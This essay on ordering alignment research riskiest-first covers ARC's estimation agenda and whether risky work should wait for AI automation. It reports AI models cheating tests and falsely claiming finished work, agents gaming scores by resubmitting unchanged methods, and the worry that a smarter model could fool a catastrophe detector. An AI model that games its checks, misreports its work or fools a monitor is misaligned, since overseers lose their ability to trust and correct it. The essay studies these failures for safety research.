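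The basic principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", is that developers can find the explanation while they train the network, with about as much additional computing as the training itself uses. This stronger version is very close to the risky step from 2022.

### What ARC learned from random networks

ARC studied rare events with methods that use a model's internals, and according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, these beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler models with random weights. Random networks are the simplest case because they have no learned structure, so the estimator can work without an explanation.

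Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe ARC's best method so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a basic neural network made of layers of neurons. The method starts with the statistics of the random inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks averages, and more detailed versions also track how two, three or four neurons vary together.

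On networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, the advantage fell to a factor of between 10 and 100. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method also worked well for rare events. With the compute needed for about 5,700 sampled runs, its typical error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

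Wu and colleagues proved that the method beats sampling on sufficiently wide networks of any fixed depth, if the neurons use a certain class of functions. They conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer and K is the number of neurons whose joint variation the method tracks. At K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 without widening the network would multiply this limit by 8³, or 512.

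In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to get help with deeper networks, which it described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest started with networks of eight hidden layers and then moved to 32. The best entries in the warm-up round seem to have been variants of ARC's own method, combined with small networks trained to use the method's estimates. As of late September 2026, ARC hadn't listed any results from the later rounds among its posts.

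There has been much less progress on trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the method may be less efficient because their guarantees apply only to random networks, and a network becomes less random as it trains.

By 2025, ARC had also partly solved the case of a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. 4o4 AI's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters* reports that the largest fully trained network ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. GPT-3, which Christiano used as an example in 2022, has 175 billion.

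### Five ingredients

Mike Winer, who worked on the random networks research, gives his own view of the agenda in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He lists five ingredients, the last of which is optional.

| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that don't rely on sampling | Beat sampling on wide, shallow random networks |
| Ways to identify learned structure and give it to the estimator | No non-trivial case fully understood |
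| Ways to handle real-world data | Little work so far, but the questions are now well defined |
| Something to align the model to | Little recent work; Winer thinks this is the most neglected part |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly on hold; Winer can't say how it would work |

Anomaly detection corresponds to the third step of the 2022 plan, so ARC used to work on it alongside the risky step and now leaves it until last. The new order is better because ARC has to find explanations before it can check them. It also makes the agenda depend less on anomaly detection, which Matolcsi thought would flag harmless surprises as tampering.

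However, the problem that anomaly detection was meant to solve remains. Neyman and colleagues warn that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could find ways to fool it. Winer writes that anomaly detection would have helped with this kind of problem, because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because somebody hacked the cameras. Without it, the detector, or whatever else the model is aligned to, has to be harder to fool.

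The second ingredient, identifying learned structure, is now the riskiest. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compressed recipe for producing the network. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without using any human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed could recreate the network. Running that program would take as long as the original training, so the explanation might also need longer programs that run faster.

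Winer admits that many of these ideas are half-baked, which he attributes to ARC not having even one non-trivial example that it fully understands. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

ARC has already given up on one version of this ingredient. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights can hide an algorithm this way, then in the worst case nobody can explain the finished network. ARC therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training. Like Thornley with the shutdown button, ARC used an apparent impossibility to decide which assumption to drop.

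Without that assumption, ARC would need to be involved from the start of training. Matolcsi had asked what would happen if an AI company kept building on a model it had trained before ARC's method existed. He thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### A new answer on brute facts

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave a new reply to Matolcsi's biggest worry. ARC no longer wanted to treat anything that follows from a computation as a brute fact. For instance, a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns because of the rules of the game, so ARC's method should be able to explain that value. Only facts about the outside world, such as which surname follows "Barack", would come from data.

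The method wouldn't treat "the model always behaves well" as a brute fact about the world, because it would select for simple facts. A claim about everything the model does is roughly as complicated as the model itself, while the link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of the model.

ARC also thought it no longer had to decide which behaviours to explain. It now hoped for one explanation, about as large as the network, that would cover all the structure the network had learned. The estimator could leave anything unimportant until somebody asked about it, and would then spend extra time on the question.

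The reply's distinction is clear for closed systems such as chess, but language models learn from the outside world and also do their own computation on what they have learned. The ARC researcher agreed that separating what a model has learned from what it computes would take work, and wanted to leave this until ARC could explain networks in closed systems. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

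The researcher also acknowledged that these changes made the agenda look much more ambitious, but said they moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. This order is better even if the agenda is no more likely to succeed, because ARC should find out sooner if it fails. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess, it won't be able to attribute the failure to brute facts about the world.

### Christiano's two bets

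Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026. He wrote that the plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. This second bet is essentially the conjecture he could neither prove nor refute in 2022.

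He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That is much lower than one might expect from the two bets alone. If the first had a 90% chance of succeeding and the second 45%, both would succeed about 40% of the time. Either he thinks the second bet has much less than a 50% chance, or he sees a lot of risk in the goals' other requirements, which include handling real-world data and finishing in time.

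Christiano also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. An agenda that can fail this quickly is valuable. The period he named hasn't ended, and ARC has announced neither success nor failure.

His 2022 forecast of significant progress within six months is a reason not to rely too much on this forecast. By early 2025, according to Matolcsi, ARC had postponed trying to build a full formal language for explanations, and in 2026 Winer still couldn't describe how the checking would work.

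### Was this riskiest-first?

*How To Choose A Subproblem* says that ARC chooses its overall direction mainly by failure per unit of time. ARC's approach has several points of failure, and failure at any one of them would be an enormous setback. The essay adds that most of ARC's day-to-day projects, by contrast, have value even when a particular task fails.

ARC doesn't seem to have worked on the riskiest part of its agenda first. Christiano named the main risk in 2022, but four years later ARC's best results were about networks in which there is nothing to explain.

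The best defence is that random networks are an easier version of the risky part. A trained network still contains much of the random-looking mess it started with, mixed with what it has learned. ARC researchers say that people studying trained networks often explain part of a behaviour and find the rest "messy", without knowing whether the mess matters. A method that can't handle the mess on its own is unlikely to handle it when mixed with learned structure.

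One of ARC's researchers wrote during the contest that if no adequate methods exist for random networks, ARC wants to learn this sooner and give up on the project. The random case is therefore a decisive test by the standard in the first section.

The sorting rule can also support this order. Suppose the random case has a 25% chance of failing and takes a year, while learned structure has a 70% chance of failing and takes three years. The random case then has a higher failure probability per month (2.1% against 1.9%), so ARC should do it first even though it is much less likely to fail.

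A good result on random networks says little about the harder problem, though. Suppose ARC gives itself a 40% chance of being able to explain learned structure. It expects to succeed on random networks 95% of the time if it can, and 80% of the time if it can't. Failure would lower the 40% to 14%, but success would raise it only to 44%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The case for working on random networks therefore gets weaker as the work succeeds. ARC has already shown that it can beat sampling when the network is wide and shallow. Depth is still a test, but extending the method to one more type of random network would reveal little about learned structure. Winer partly disagrees because he thinks ARC still learns important lessons from each new type. A commenter on the contest, however, expected the mess in trained networks to look quite different from that in random ones, in which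 case much of this work might not apply to trained networks.

ARC could also repeat the mistake researchers made with sparse autoencoders in 2024, because beating sampling on random networks is another easily measured goal. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Matolcsi and Winer more or less agree on a better test. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope for more realistic cases. Winer wants similar toy examples. ARC could leave more of the random case to contestants and to academics, who Winer thinks could each take a different type of network. Its own researchers could then spend well over 30% of their time on learned structure.

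## Should the riskiest part wait for better AI systems?

If the riskiest part is a conceptual question, it usually shouldn't wait. Waiting makes sense when AI is quickly reducing the work a component takes and the team will still have time to act on a bad result. AI has clearly started to reduce the work of proving precisely stated claims and solving problems that software can score. There is much less sign that it is making it easier to decide what to prove or measure, which is often where an alignment agenda is most likely to fail.

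### What a year's delay costs

The sorting rule assumes that a component takes the same amount of work whenever the team starts it, and that an answer is equally useful whenever it arrives. Rapid progress in AI casts doubt on both.

Suppose a component takes 18 months of work today, and the work needed halves with each year of delay. A team that starts now will know in month 18 whether the component works. A team that waits a year needs only nine months of work but won't know until month 21, so waiting is a mistake if the team has to decide by month 20.

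This version assumes a team keeps the tools it had when it started. If the team can adopt better tools as they appear, starting now looks much better.

| Months of waiting | Work, tools fixed at the start | Verdict | Work, tools upgraded along the way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | month 18.0 | 12.3 | month 12.3 |
| 6 | 12.7 | month 18.7 | 9.5 | month 15.5 |
| 12 | 9.0 | month 21.0 | 7.2 | month 19.2 |
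| 24 | 4.5 | month 28.5 | 4.0 | month 28.0 |

If a team keeps the tools it starts with, a six-month wait is worthwhile because it saves more than five months of work and delays the result by only about three weeks. If the team instead upgrades its tools as it works, the same wait saves less than three months of work and delays the result by more than three months.

Waiting can bring the verdict forward only if the component is long and the team can't upgrade its tools after starting. A month's wait cuts the remaining work by about 5.6%, which saves more than a month only if the component would take more than about 18 months. A team would reach a verdict on a three-year component in month 36 if it started now, and in month 30 if it waited a year. A team that can upgrade its tools never gets an earlier verdict by waiting, because it gets the same improvements while working.

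A late verdict is also worth less. In the first section's example, an agenda had a 40% chance of being feasible, and a team that learned it was infeasible could switch to a project worth 3. Suppose that project adds 0.25 in value for every month of work before a deadline in month 30. A verdict in month 18 leaves twelve months, so it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A verdict in month 21 leaves nine months and is worth 1.35. The three-month delay reduces the verdict's value by a quarter, and with a deadline in month 24 it would reduce it by half.

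Whether to wait also depends on what the team would do in the meantime. Any work on the agenda's other components will be wasted if the riskiest part turns out to be impossible, as Mayer warned. The team would risk much less by working on a different agenda.

### Leike's proposal and Wentworth's objection

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that human researchers aim for an AI system aligned just well enough to do alignment research, then use it to help align more capable systems. He suggested this because a complete solution to alignment may be beyond human researchers. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas. His plan depended on people finding it easier to judge a proposal than to come up with one.

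OpenAI took up a version of this the following year. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent systems in four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth writes that the most common way to avoid the hard parts of alignment is to leave them to a future AI and try to align that AI without understanding them. The next most common is to ignore them on the grounds that there isn't time to solve them. He thinks such workarounds will fail and leave researchers no closer to solving the hard parts. He accepts that failed shortcuts can show where the hard parts are, but argues that a researcher who knows a hard part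 well enough to avoid it already knows where it is.

One commenter suggested that if a hard part is impossible, researchers could try to prove that it is. Another defended shortcuts by pointing out that machine learning is one, since it solves tasks whose details nobody understands. This commenter expected any realistic solution to alignment to be some kind of shortcut too.

That is a fair reply to Wentworth, but the shortcut works in machine learning largely because people can measure how good the result is. Leike's plan replaces one risky component with another, people's ability to tell good alignment research from bad.

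### Can people judge the research?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher, because the superintelligence would be one. The reverse may not be true, so delegating alignment research to AI could work even if people can't align a superintelligence by themselves. One objection is that nearly all the difficulty might lie in making the automated researcher trustworthy. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own.

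He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model gives dishonest answers. Other work resembles normal science, where people interpret results but can check their interpretations with mathematics or more experiments. In conceptual research, people think and argue about an answer but never see whether it was right.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, given how well people have judged work in physics and biology. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling disagreements in fields such as philosophy. His examples of conceptual research in alignment include the original proposals for amplification and debate. The history of debate supports him, since the obfuscated arguments problem became clear only after people had run debates.

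He therefore wants to automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on methods for supervising AI, or study how models work internally. He guesses that people can build the first trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he isn't sure. Even if this plan works, he thinks slowing the development of more capable AI will remain very important, because the automated researchers will need time to do the work.

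Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even if AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, they could help people produce a badly wrong estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be safe, without anyone noticing. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes, so ten results that agree could be little more evidence than one. In most fields later work exposes such errors, but in alignment people might not discover them until a dangerous system has been released.

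They also report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to hand the riskiest component to an AI system and be told honestly if it is infeasible.

### Research that can't be hurried

Soares has argued that some alignment research takes years of serial thought. Each idea depends on the one before, so adding researchers doesn't speed it up much.

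In the 18-month example, suppose that 12 months are serial thought and six are experiments, and that AI halves only the time for experiments. If the team waits a year, the component then takes 15 months, and the verdict arrives in month 27. Waiting saves the team three months of work but delays the verdict by nine months. An AI system might also do the serial thinking, and much faster than a person, but that would require a system that is good at this kind of thinking and people who can tell that it is.

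When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he gave a different reason not to wait. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years, not decades, to find another approach. He expects that time to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up much of people's attention. AI systems would speed up many things, but their conceptual work might still be designed to look good in the short term. Even if they found a real solution, people might not understand it quickly enough to trust it.

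He also doubts that researchers will learn much about what to look for by waiting until existing methods fail. He thinks systems may change less on the way to superhuman AI than they did in the past ten years, so people can do much of the thinking now.

Christiano was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this, so he had a reason to argue for starting now. But ARC was also hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. ARC is starting now and upgrading its tools as it goes, which is the approach in the table that gives the earliest verdict.

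### Ten faults with benchmarks

Three results from 2026 give some idea of what alignment work AI can already do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes research at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score based on several public benchmarks. It could see the other agents' results and repeat the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from them altogether.

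The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved scores on the hidden benchmarks and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that they didn't need much guidance on this kind of problem.

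A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the agents it caught had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

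These figures come from Anthropic and its collaborators, who have published their code and benchmarks. The figures show that alignment work can become very cheap when there is a good score to aim for. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because such scores existed, and they give ARC's old problem of eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work that is harder to supervise. Even with the ten faults, improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked more widely, so people first had to assemble several good tests.

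They also expect progress to slow on faults that appear only after an AI system has worked for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but not when each takes a week.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. They took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper.

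The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' mistakes show how working on the riskiest part first can go wrong. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, got a poor result and moved on to something safer. One agent's task was to design a detector that warns when a model is seeing data unlike its training data. It rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original researchers called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

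A test like this is worth very little. Suppose an agent rejects an infeasible component 95% of the time, but also rejects a feasible one 60% of the time. A rejection would then lower a 40% chance of feasibility only to 30%. In the first section's example, a perfect probe was worth 1.8. This one would be worth 0.03, because even after a rejection the team has almost no reason to prefer its other project.

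Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to claim that no detector was possible. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions. More capable models have since come out, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer ones.

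The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and its reviews were one hopeful sign. Over fifteen rounds it never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it never saw a good paper, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised one.

### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

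Software has checked some of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Independent mathematicians have confirmed much less. International Business Times Australia reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings, and that experts haven't yet confirmed the results on famous problems. OpenAI also kept its prompts private, which makes it harder to judge how much help the model had.

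Computer checking has already made some of this work easier to trust. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described proofs of this kind as hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company released solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that people helped prepare the Lean proofs.

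People can't use Lean to determine whether a result is new or important. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group called October's release the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work. Christiano expects the same delay with AI solutions to alignment, when there may be much less time.

### What can wait

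The best work to leave for better AI systems is proving claims that somebody has already stated exactly. The theorem about prover-estimator debate is a good example, because a complete Lean proof would have exposed the mistake in its first version. But Lean can't check whether the questions people care about have stable arguments.

When AI systems have already made a test easier, the team should run it now. If a model can attempt a proof in a few hours, the first attempt needn't wait until next year, even if the team puts off months of its own work on the same proof. The team can repeat the attempt whenever a better model comes out. A failed attempt shouldn't discourage anyone if the model rarely finds proofs even for true statements. For example, if it finds proofs for one in eleven of the true statements it tries, a failure lowers the chance that a statement is true only from 40% to 38%.

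Engineering work can often wait too, and so can fixing faults that have good benchmarks. The agents in both studies could already do most of this, and the next ones will probably do it better.

There is much less reason to postpone a conceptual component, such as a definition of deception. Nobody has shown that AI is greatly reducing the effort this work takes, and people would struggle to check an AI system's answer. Finishing the conceptual component also makes other components easier to hand over to AI systems, just as exact definitions made Friedl and colleagues' theorem possible.

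In the invented agenda, the best order depends on which component's work shrinks over time. Suppose the work for one component halves every year, the work for the other two stays the same, and the team does each component with the tools it had when it started that component. If the application's work shrinks, the search method should still go first. That order takes 19.8 months on average, compared with 22.7 for starting with the application. If the search method's work shrinks, the application should go first, because that order takes an average of 17.5 months instead of 21.3.

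A search method for deception involves both kinds of work: deciding what would count as finding deception, and building and running the search. A team could do the first part now and prepare models in which it already knows whether there is deception to find. Later AI systems could then do much of the searching, and the team could use the prepared models to score them.
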